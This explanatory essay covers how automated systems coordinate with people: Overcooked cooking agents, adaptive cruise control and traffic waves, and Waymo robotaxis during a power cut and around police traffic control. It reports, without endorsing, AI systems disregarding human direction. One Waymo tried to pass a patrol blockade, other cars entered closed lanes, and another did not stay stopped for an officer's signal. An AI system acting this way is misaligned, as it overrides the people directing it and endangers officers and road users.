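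One of the five layouts, Asymmetric Advantages, puts the cooks in separate rooms with two pots they can both reach. The self-play agents learned to use only the top pot, but a person paired with one uses both. When the person starts carrying onions to the bottom pot, the agent stands waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top one. The person gets no help with the bottom pot, so the pair makes fewer soups than two cooks should.

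In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if traffic would flow in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a cramped one, an agent carrying soup kept trying to go right and then down when a person stood in that path, although down and then right would have worked. Carroll and colleagues call their reading of these episodes speculative, but it fits another result. When they used the self-play agents to predict people's next moves, the agents often gave almost no probability to the move the person made.

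The agents have learned a plan that doesn't account for a partner who departs from it. They don't resist the person, as a lane-keeping assistant does. The person's choice of pot or direction is useful information even if it is no better than the agent's, because it shows where the person will be a few seconds later.

### What Carroll and colleagues measured

The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing together, and kept between 12 and 17 games for each layout. They split the recordings in two and trained a model on each half to imitate what people did in each situation. One model served as a practice partner, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for a person in tests. Both models were crude and sometimes walked into an obstacle again and again, so the researchers made them take a random action after three time steps in one place.

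The researchers then compared agents trained by self-play, by *population-based training*, and by practising with the human model. In population-based training, a group of agents (here only three) practise with one another, and an altered copy of the best periodically replaces the worst.

The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves. Their scores fell so far with the proxy human that they struggled to match an agent that merely imitated people. The agent that had trained with the human model did much better. Part of the drop came from the human side, because people are slower and make mistakes, and no partner can fully make up for that. Even an agent trained on the proxy itself scored lower than self-play agents did with their copies.

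A model of people did not help when the agent relied on it too heavily. The researchers also built a planning program that treated the human model's predictions as exact. When paired with the proxy, which was built from the other half of the recordings, the program often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about level with the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training), but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think the advantage shrank because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the proxy couldn't do.

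The researchers had removed 41 games before this analysis. Some were broken, and in others people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). Excluding those games is defensible if the aim is to measure cooperation, but it removed some of the people whose behaviour varied most.

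### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation. A clumsy practice partner gets the agent into more situations, and that might be what helps, whether or not the partner resembles a person. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents separately by self-play and paired each with the others. They then trained ten more, still only with copies, but began the practice games from positions that had come up when different agents played together. The average scores were:

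| Layout | With a copy | With a stranger | With a stranger, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Varying the starting positions recovered most of the loss. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents in this game fail with unfamiliar partners mainly because they encounter situations they haven't practised.

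That is good evidence about how agents work with unfamiliar agents, but weaker evidence about people. In the Cramped Room, replacing an agent's copy with a stranger lowered the score by 2 points. Yet when Gessler and colleagues used that layout to test agents that Carroll's team had put online, a person could make the agents fail by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners, or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down, although they had learned every step needed to make more soup. Separately trained agents evidently don't scatter plates like this, so pairing them with one another would not have revealed the problem.

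### Training with a varied cast

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a fix that needs no recordings of people. In *fictitious co-play*, designers train a set of partners by self-play, each from a different random start, and save copies of each at beginner, intermediate and expert level. They freeze these partners and train a new agent to maximise the average of S(π, p) over every partner p in the pool. If half the pool goes anticlockwise, the rigid rule loses half its games in training, and the exception in the flexible rule raises the average score.

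The researchers trained the agent with 32 partners, each at three stages of training. Together, the agent and a model of human play made 10.6 deliveries per game. When the researchers left out the beginners and middling players, that fell to 4.7, even though the pool still contained 32 experts with habits of their own. With a partner that acted at random, the same change reduced deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Practice with incompetent partners seems to have mattered more than practice with experts who played differently, but beginners also create unusual situations, so this doesn't settle the argument about why the method works.

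In a study with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with different agents, the fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries than agents trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population or with a human model. People also preferred it, and it divided its work between two pots about as evenly as they did. However, the human model was a weak baseline because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games per layout and used half of that data to train it.

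Later methods try to make the training partners differ more. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) rewards variety within the pool of partners. Its agent carried soup round the ring in either direction, depending on where the person stood. Across the five layouts, it did about as well with people as people did with each other.

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agent practised only with copies of itself, in layouts drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. A habit such as "use the top pot" is of little use when the pots' positions change from kitchen to kitchen. In their study with people, this agent scored higher than agents trained with varied partners, and participants rated it the best to cooperate with.

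Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent in varied kitchens with varied partners. They also trained it to predict what would happen next, which requires some ability to predict the partner's actions. Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six kinds of agent. The combined method had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was an expert, leaving the partner to add the last onion, but used its onion to finish a two-onion soup in a different pot when its partner was a beginner.

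### Language models as cooks

By November 2026, language models could write programs that cooperate with strangers far better than agents trained with older methods. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program for a game, test it against copies of itself and revise it. They then paired programs from separate sessions. In one kitchen, where partners must work out a shared convention during play, ordinary self-play agents averaged 194 points with copies of themselves and −30 with strangers. Fictitious co-play agents averaged 95 and 23, and programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 231 and 218.

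These strangers were programs written by the same model. Pairs written by different models also did well, but all these models learn from large amounts of human writing, so their programs may reflect the same ideas about what a sensible partner does. People share those ideas too, which could help the programs work with human partners. However, no people took part, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people.

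Another of their tests used Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. When the researchers gave the models a written guide to conventions that human players use, all four did much better with a bot programmed to follow those conventions. With bots trained on records of human games, in which not everyone follows the conventions, two models improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

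### Whose variation is in the training?

A varied pool of training partners lets an agent handle a wider range of behaviour, but the designers still decide what goes into the pool. Strouse and colleagues say that choosing partners by hand can introduce the researchers' own biases. Training many partners doesn't guarantee variety either. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) found that a pool of 30 partners in a modified kitchen had converged on similar behaviour, and that the agent trained with them learned to let its partner do the work.

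Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that every partner in the usual pool has learned to maximise the game's own score, whereas a person may want something else. They gave some partners different preferences by adding rewards or penalties for actions such as picking up an onion. This covers more of what people do, but someone still has to write the list of preferences. Recordings of people also have gaps. Yu and colleagues found that human players divided up the cooking and delivering in ways that models trained on recorded games never did.

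Even the agent that adjusts to its partner's skill has learned fairly coarse information about that partner. Zhang and colleagues report that its internal state reflects how good the partner is more than what the partner is trying to do. They also report that it predicts people's movements better when the pair is scoring well. The agent could therefore treat a skilled person as a beginner when they do something odd for a good reason. The robot in the off-switch game made a similar mistake when it counted improvisations as slips.

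High scores can hide the problem because people compensate. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action set up the other's, as when a person leaves an onion on the counter and the agent collects it for a soup that is later delivered. People paired with leading agents often scored well with few such exchanges. The agents often failed to respond when people offered to cooperate this way, but in many kitchens one player can make soup alone. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) likewise found that people paired with an agent tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible change in the score.

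The studies also limit how much people can vary. Games last a few minutes at most, and researchers may discard the data of people who don't play along. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) paired people with a language-model agent in real time. It checked its recordings for participants who never cooperated, and kept 68 of 71 after removing passive players and incomplete data. A more fundamental limit is that the score depends only on soup. A cook in a real kitchen might drop everything because a colleague has burned a hand. Nothing like that can happen in Overcooked, so these experiments show how well agents cope with different ways of making soup, but not what they would do with a partner who had a good reason to stop.

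## Adaptive cruise control and the variability of human drivers

Drivers in a line of traffic also have to coordinate with strangers, and each driver's habits affect everyone behind them. Suppose one driver in heavy traffic eases off for a moment. The driver behind reacts slightly late and has to brake slightly harder, and the next driver harder still. Some way back, a car stops altogether. The stoppage moves backward along the road as cars leave it at the front and join it at the rear. This is a *stop-and-go wave*. It is also called a phantom jam, because drivers who get through it find nothing that could have caused it.

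A wave develops when a disturbance grows as it passes from car to car. If a leader slows by 1 km/h and each of the 24 cars behind it enlarges the disturbance by 10%, the last car slows by 1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8 km/h. If each car instead shrinks the disturbance by 10%, the last car slows by 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08 km/h, which is too little for anyone to notice. A line of vehicles has *string stability* if disturbances shrink as they travel back through it.

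*Adaptive cruise control* (ACC) uses a sensor to measure the distance and speed of the car ahead, and software works the accelerator and brake to keep a gap that the driver has chosen. In June 2026, a large study argued that the variability of human drivers keeps traffic smooth and that the uniformity of ACC creates traffic waves. The claim is surprising because ACC doesn't get bored or distracted, and *Modeling and Analysis of Mixed Traffic Flow Considering Driver Stochasticity* describes it as widely believed that randomness in people's driving is the main cause of traffic fluctuations.

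### Waves on a ring road

The older view has good experimental support. In Japan, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had about 20 people drive round a circular track, each following the car in front. Stop-and-go waves appeared even though the track had no junctions and nobody changed lanes.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) repeated this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle, including one that could switch to automatic speed control. In each of three experiments, a wave appeared within three minutes while people were driving all the cars. The researchers let it run for at least 45 seconds, then changed how that one car drove.

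In the first experiment, the automated car held a fixed speed close to the traffic's average and slowed only when the gap ahead became too small. An ordinary driver in a stop-and-go wave speeds up when the car ahead pulls away, then has to brake when that car stops. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time, while the gap in front of it grows and shrinks. The cars behind it have a steady car to follow.

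At the best setting, 7.5 metres per second, the standard deviation of speed across all the cars fell by 81% and fuel consumption by 43%. Hard braking dropped from 8.6 events per car per kilometre to 0.12, and 14% more traffic got round the track. When the researchers raised the target speed to 8 metres per second, faster than the traffic could go, a wave returned. Another formed after they switched off the automatic control.

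Stern and colleagues told these drivers to put "an emphasis on catching up" whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. That was sensible if the aim was to isolate the effect of one car, but it also suppressed a human adaptation that might have helped. The instruction probably doesn't fully explain the waves, though, because *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) analysed several experiments and found that speed fluctuations grew along the line whether drivers had been asked to catch up or to drive normally.

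### The Nashville test

In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway. The cars used various control programs. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary et al., 2023) describes one that ran in a single car, a Toyota RAV4, using the sensors of its factory-fitted cruise control. The program calculated one acceleration to keep the car safe if the car ahead braked suddenly, another to bring it toward a target speed, and a third to adjust for expected changes in the speed of the car ahead. It then applied the lowest of the three.

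Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic during one wave. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 metres in front of the automated car and 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower, among those up to 400 metres behind it. In a lane without an automated car, the wave continued.

The effect faded with distance. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, and the variance over the full 1,400 metres behind it was 5% higher than in front. The measurements therefore support a local benefit from one car during one wave, but provide little evidence of what all 100 cars achieved together.

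### Cruise control makes waves too

The automated cars in these tests ran programs designed to damp waves. Cruise control that people can buy has a different job. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They followed a lead car through set changes of speed and fitted this equation to each model's behaviour:

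acceleration = k₁ × (s − η − T × v) + k₂ × (v_ahead − v)

Here s is the gap, v the car's own speed and v_ahead the speed of the car in front. The desired gap is η + T × v, where T is the time gap in seconds, so it grows linearly with speed. The first bracket is the error in the gap, which the feedback controller reduces. The gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to that error and to a difference in speed. Gunter and colleagues also allowed for a delay of up to a second in sensing the car ahead.

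All seven models were string-unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. Some algebra shows how far off they were. Leaving the delay out, a line of identical cars that obey this equation damps every disturbance only if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

The left side is between 0.3 and 0.9 for the 14 sets of fitted values. The delay makes the condition harder to meet. One of the cars, at its shortest setting, had k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and T = 0.82, which gives 0.59. To reach 2, it would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds with the same gains, or it would have to respond about three and a half times as strongly to differences in speed at the same time gap.

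Gunter and colleagues then drove seven cars of that model in a line behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. The 6 mph dip grew by an average of about 23% per car, reaching 25 mph at the last car. The last car fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which returned control to the driver. The fitted equation had predicted a milder result.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, studied a 2015 luxury electric car with string-unstable ACC and found that moderately long lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances. The tests also don't show that human drivers do better. In the study of seven models, the researchers warned that commercial ACC might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, and left the comparison to later work.

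### The case for human variability

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, attempted that comparison with four sets of data:

- 25 people driving in single file on a road in Hefei, China, with satellite positioning in every car;
- 11 drivers on a test track, who followed a lead car through the same changes of speed again and again, for 109 runs in total;
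- NGSIM, a public set of vehicle movements recorded on two Californian freeways;
- OpenACC, a public collection of recordings of 22 production cars with ACC, from five European test campaigns.

There is no large dataset of cars with ACC in ordinary traffic, so the researchers simulated a line of them. They kept the lead car's speeds from Hefei and replaced the 24 drivers behind it with copies of the equation above, all with the same parameters. In the run shown, where the leader averaged about 39 km/h, the human drivers produced no organised wave, while the simulated cars produced six bands of slow traffic that moved backward and intensified.

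They explain this by how much room people leave. At each speed, they looked at the 95th percentile of the gap, the distance that only one observation in twenty exceeds. For cars with ACC, this distance rises in a straight line with speed, while for human drivers it rises gently up to about 24 km/h and steeply after that. Like the insulation round Ashby's water bath, the extra room absorbs small disturbances. A driver who has it can let the gap shrink when the car ahead slows slightly, so the driver behind has less to react to.

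The figure of 24 km/h comes from a model of the *time headway*, the time that passes between one car and the next. Zhou and colleagues treat headway as the sum of two random parts. One follows a bell curve and represents routine following. The other is usually small and occasionally large, and represents extra caution. If the second part averages τ seconds, it contributes about 3τ to the 95th percentile. They describe how τ changes with speed v by the formula

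1/τ = A × v × exp(−B × v)

The right side peaks at v = 1/B, so τ is smallest there, at 23.7 km/h with the fitted values. Above that speed, the cautious part of the headway lengthens. The formula has one such point whatever the values of A and B, so finding one doesn't prove that people have a critical speed. Fitting two straight lines to the measured gaps gives better evidence, and in repeated tests the bend fell between about 14 and 34 km/h.

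The paper reasonably calls this a plausible mechanism. It shows that people's gaps have this shape, but it doesn't compare lines of cars with and without the shape to see whether it damps waves.

The headline result is fuel. In four scenarios, the simulated ACC cars used between 2.7 and 5.0 times as much as the human drivers:

| Scenario | Human drivers (litres per 100 km) | Simulated ACC (litres per 100 km) | Ratio |
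|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 6.1 | 28.5 | 4.7 |
| Mild disturbance | 6.3 | 31.1 | 5.0 |
| Strong disturbance | 7.4 | 32.0 | 4.3 |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 8.2 | 22.1 | 2.7 |

### What earlier studies found in Hefei

Zhou and colleagues write that human drivers "progressively dissipate" disturbances. Earlier papers on the same Hefei experiment found that they did the reverse.

The experiment took place on 19 January 2013, on 3.2 kilometres of suburban road without traffic lights. The researchers asked the leader to hold a set speed and everyone else to drive as usual without overtaking. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) found that the standard deviation of each car's speed increased from the front of the line to the back. When the leader was not very slow, the speeds of cars near the back varied by more than 20 km/h. When the leader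 drove at about 15 km/h or at 7 km/h, some cars at the back occasionally had to stop completely.

In *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2015) list 35 runs and again report growing fluctuations. In *Experimental features of emissions and fuel consumption in a car-following platoon*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2023) show that, as a consequence, cars further back used more fuel and produced more emissions. Shirui Zhou also led the 2026 paper, and Rui Jiang co-authored it.

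Even the 2026 paper contains signs of this growth. Its methods section describes the human scenarios as ranging from smooth motion to "strongly amplified oscillation". In the strong-disturbance scenario, the human drivers averaged 45 km/h but spent 15% of the time below 5 km/h. By the usual definition, the drivers in Hefei were string-unstable. The displayed run may well be smooth, but it doesn't represent the whole experiment.

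They were unstable in an unusual way, however. In standard traffic models, the fluctuations grow faster and faster along the line, as in the 10% example. In Hefei, they grew at a steady or slowing rate. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability*, offer a simple explanation. Suppose each driver matches the speed of the car ahead, apart from a small random error with standard deviation σ. The errors are independent, so some cancel, and the standard deviation of the nth follower's speed is

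σₙ = σ × √n

With σ = 1 km/h, the 24th follower's speed has a standard deviation of 4.9 km/h. A disturbance of 1 km/h that grew by 10% per car would reach 9.8 km/h over 24 cars, and at the 23% per car measured in Gunter's road test it would exceed 100 km/h if nothing limited it. Human drivers can therefore make traffic less steady and still disrupt a long line less than a controller that amplifies every disturbance.

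### Problems with the simulation

The comparison by Zhou and colleagues replaces people with machines, varied followers with identical ones, and real cars with simulated ones. Any of these changes could affect the result.

The last is a serious concern, because the 2023 study showed that simulations of a line of cars can be badly wrong. The researchers fitted standard models to individual drivers from a separate experiment, where 40 people drove round a circular track and stop-and-go waves formed. Given the real movements of the car ahead, the models predicted each car's fuel use to within about 1%. When the researchers simulated the whole line, the waves disappeared and the errors rose to 15–18%. The models had left out small variations in each person's driving, which mattered once 40 drivers followed one another.

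In the 2026 simulation, by contrast, the cars accelerate and brake too hard. Zhou and colleagues say that it limits commanded acceleration to 3 m/s² in either direction, but the root-mean-square acceleration they report, a measure of its typical size, ranges from 3.2 to 8.5 m/s². Values that stay within ±3 m/s² can't have a root mean square above 3 m/s². Zhou and colleagues attribute the excess to hard braking.

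If cars never accelerate at more than 3 m/s² and their speeds have no overall trend, their root-mean-square acceleration can't exceed √(3b), where b is the hardest braking. A value of 8.5 m/s² therefore requires braking of at least 24 m/s², but an ordinary car on a dry road can manage only about 10. The figures for three of the four scenarios would require harder braking than that.

The speeds also look odd. In the stable scenario, the simulated cars averaged 28 km/h with a standard deviation of 31, so some must have gone faster than 60. Real cruise control wouldn't exceed the speed its driver had set, but the published equation has no such limit. The fuel estimate counts only forward acceleration, which the simulation restricts, but a car that loses speed impossibly fast still has to burn fuel to regain it.

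The fuel ratios are therefore poor estimates of how ACC affects fuel use on real roads. Zhou and colleagues say that the ratios come from one calibrated system and don't apply to all ACC. They also note that they studied only a single lane, so their results don't cover lane changes or traffic that mixes human drivers and automated cars. The claim that commercial ACC can amplify disturbances doesn't depend on their simulation, because Gunter and colleagues observed it in real cars.

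### The control law matters more than the driver

Stern and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly separates the effect of who is driving from the effect of the rule they follow. After a wave had formed, a trained driver replaced the automatic control. An observer told the driver the average speed of the previous lap, and the driver held that speed unless safety required going slower. The wave weakened, then returned when the driver went back to closing gaps like everyone else.

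| | A person applies the rule | A machine applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the car ahead | Waves formed on the ring road in every experiment (Stern and colleagues) | A 6 mph dip grew to 25 mph over seven cars (Gunter and colleagues) |
| Hold the average speed and let the gap vary | Speed variation fell by 50% (Stern and colleagues) | Speed variation fell by 81% (Stern and colleagues) |

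In both rows, changing who applied the rule made less difference than changing the rule. The machine held the average speed better than the person did, but the two tried different target speeds, so the gap between 50% and 81% doesn't measure human error alone. In Nashville, too, Hayat and colleagues had the driver follow the computer's commands by hand when traffic was too slow for the automatic control to re-engage.

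Differences in following distance explain how human drivers can cause waves in one experiment and look steadier than machines in another. Drivers told to close every gap behave much like a cruise control on a short setting. Drivers and machines that leave more room can absorb a disturbance. In simulations by Gunter and colleagues, the longest gap setting made disturbances grow more slowly in almost every model.

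### Random variation and adaptation

Zhou and colleagues use the word "variability" both for drivers adapting to the situation, such as by leaving more room at higher speeds, and for gaps that wander while nothing else changes. These two kinds of behaviour need separating. Jiang and colleagues recorded an example of the second in 2014. A car in Hefei was following at a nearly constant 25 km/h, about 15 metres behind the car in front, when the gap began to fluctuate and grew to more than 30 metres, with no change in speed to explain it.

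The 95th percentile of the gap rises both when drivers deliberately leave more room and when they let the gap drift, so it can't be used to tell these drivers apart. Only deliberately leaving more room clearly fits the paper's account of "adaptive" behaviour, although a gap left by accident can also absorb a slowdown.

Other evidence suggests that random variation does harm. When Tian and colleagues widened the range of gaps that their simulated drivers tolerated without reacting, oscillations grew much faster. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) shows that random errors in measuring the distance to the car ahead can start waves in an otherwise stable model. These errors are noise in the strict sense, and an automated system would benefit from filtering them out.

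This fits Ashby's point that variation helps only when it tracks the situation. If Zhou and colleagues are right about the extra room people leave above 24 km/h, a designer could program cruise control to leave it too, without copying the wandering gaps. They similarly recommend controllers whose spacing adapts to speed, and say the aim isn't to mimic human inconsistency.

### Cars that all react alike

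The last part of the claim is that uniformity is itself dangerous. Identical machines can fail together, as when driverless taxis with the same software stall at the same time. In a line of identical cars, each one can amplify the same disturbances as the car ahead.

Suppose one model of car enlarges slow fluctuations by 20% and shrinks quick ones by 10%, while another does the opposite. In a line of 24 cars of the first model, slow fluctuations grow about 80-fold. In a line with 12 of each, both kinds of fluctuation grow by a factor of (1.2 × 0.9)¹² ≈ 2.5. The mixed line still amplifies fluctuations, but far less than a line of either model alone. The order of the cars doesn't matter because the factors multiply. *Stability of multi-population traffic flows* (2022) likewise concludes that, in mixed groups of drivers, how much a group steadies or unsettles traffic depends on its share of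 the cars and not on their positions. It also warns that small experiments can underestimate instability, which is a reason for caution about results from 22 or 25 cars.

Mixing works in this example because the two models have different weaknesses. The seven models that Gunter and colleagues tested share a weakness. In the fitted equation, any car that fails the stability condition amplifies sufficiently slow fluctuations, and all 14 combinations of model and gap setting fail it by a wide margin. A line made up of all seven models would therefore still amplify those fluctuations. Diversity among controllers may be a useful design measure, but here it would not replace a better control law. Zhou and colleagues gave every simulated follower the same parameters, so their results can't separate the effect of uniformity on amplification from the effect of the control law itself.

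## Driverless taxis and people who direct traffic by hand

A driverless taxi's software has to handle situations that adaptive cruise control leaves to the driver, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Officers do this when the normal rules don't cover what has happened, such as a power cut or a crash. The software has to detect the officer, recognize that the officer's signals override the traffic light, and follow them for as long as they apply. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has had trouble with several of these steps.

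### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve round them. One resident saw five of them crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

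Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo posted three days later. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm its choice first. This is *remote assistance*, in which staff at a distance answer requests when it is unclear how an automated vehicle should proceed. This had worked in smaller outages, but this time requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

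A queue like this can form suddenly. Waymo's post doesn't give the real figures, but as a made-up example, suppose ten staff each answer one request a minute. If nine requests arrive every minute, they can keep up. If 14 arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute, so after half an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next car to need help will wait 12 minutes. The backlog can also grow faster as cars wait, because a waiting car may block others that then need help too.

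Asking a person for help is less useful when the answer is slow. In the basic off-switch game the person answers at once, so an unsure robot loses nothing by checking with someone reliable. But a car that asks at a junction may block it until someone answers. If asking gains 4 points on average and each minute of waiting subtracts 1 point, the car should ask when the answer takes 10 seconds but not when it takes 12 minutes. The wait depends on how many other cars are asking, so a rule that works for one car can jam a city when hundreds follow it. In the blackout the cars deferred to people, but too few people were free to answer.

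There may have been other causes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the outage had cut the wireless links, or that the cars' software had rejected suggestions from remote staff. He also noticed in the pictures that some Waymos were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car separately. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that the queue was overloaded, but it doesn't rule out rejected suggestions or freeing cars in the wrong order.

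The jam also depended on what the cars did while they waited. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes stopping when in doubt as an important safety feature that can still block a road for hours. In one earlier case, 20 cars run by Waymo's former rival Cruise lost contact with their remote staff and trapped another driver among them. Smith wants a minimum standard for a safe fallback. He says that if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably shouldn't be classed as level 4, the industry's grade for cars that don't need a human driver as backup.

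Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to struggle. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights. It says it paused the service as the outage continued and city officials urged residents to stay off the streets.

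Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is a good fix if staff had almost always been answering yes, because one fact about the power supply replaces thousands of nearly identical questions. But if staff had often stopped a car from making a mistake, fewer questions will mean more mistakes. Waymo's post doesn't include a figure for how often staff said no, which would settle this. It mentions that police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, but not how the cars responded to them.

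### The traffic break on Interstate 280

California's highway patrol can empty a stretch of freeway with a *traffic break*, which Mack Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more patrol cars enter the freeway, turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Traffic bunches up behind them, and the road ahead empties for long enough to remove debris or clear a crash. The first traffic break Hogan encountered confused him, but he slowed down and stayed back anyway.

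On 6 November 2026, officers used a traffic break to clear debris from the northbound side of Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A driverless Waymo reached the line of stopped cars and tried to get around them. Brian Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edges toward an opening near the patrol cars and pauses. A patrol car then swerves into the gap, and the Waymo eventually returns to the stopped lane.

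Other accounts of the video make the car sound less cautious. In *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, Maxwell (2026) says the car sped past traffic, came dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point put on its turn signal. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) says it drove briefly on the shoulder before police blocked that too.

An officer running a traffic break weaves the patrol car to signal drivers to stay back. The car moves much like one with a drunk driver, but behind a drunk driver it might be reasonable to look for a safe way past. Telling the two apart requires knowing who is driving and why, as well as how the car is moving.

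The officers improvised again and solved the problem by blocking the way with their cars. This works on any vehicle that avoids collisions, even if its software doesn't recognise the police. Hogan worries about a car getting through, because it would then be driving on a stretch that workers or police believe is closed. He doesn't think this one would have done much harm, because Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things.

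The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, although it had a way to reach the company. Maxwell reports that California rules in force since 1 July 2026 require companies to run an emergency line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that no more of its cars may enter until the incident is over. These measures suit a fire or a flood better than a traffic break, because a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds and an officer weaving across a freeway has little time to make a call.

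### When the officer disappears from view

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns the cars, so such a recall usually means a software update, not a trip to a garage. One recall concerned police and other emergency staff who direct traffic at junctions. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions, something then briefly obstructed the officer, and there was a collision. The article doesn't mention what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the officer had presumably signalled the car to stop.

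This could happen if a command counts only while the car can see it. Compare two rules that a designer might write:

- Stop while the cameras show an officer signalling stop.
- Stop when the cameras show an officer signalling stop, and stay stopped until an officer waves the car on or there is other good evidence that the order has ended.

The rules give the same result as long as the view is clear. But suppose a bus passes between the car and the officer for three seconds. Under the first rule, the order lapses and the car follows the traffic light again. If the light is green, the car enters the junction, even though the officer was holding it back to override the light, perhaps while an ambulance crossed. The officer can't see the car move either, because the bus is in the way.

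Tracking the officer's position wouldn't be enough to prevent this. A car could calculate that the officer is still behind the bus, and so avoid hitting them, but keep no record of their instructions. The officer's correction would then lapse, as it did with the heating controller, but within seconds.

The second rule can also fail. If the officer leaves while the bus is blocking the car's view, the car may sit at a green light indefinitely, so the designer must also specify what ends a command.

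The short public description doesn't rule out that the officer changed the signal while out of view, in which case the car missed a new order. Rivers's wording fits a lapsed order better. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, the same day as the traffic break and almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

The other recall, Waymo's second for this kind of fault in under five months, concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. In the filing for the earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 entries into construction zones that spring. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane seven times on 18 May.

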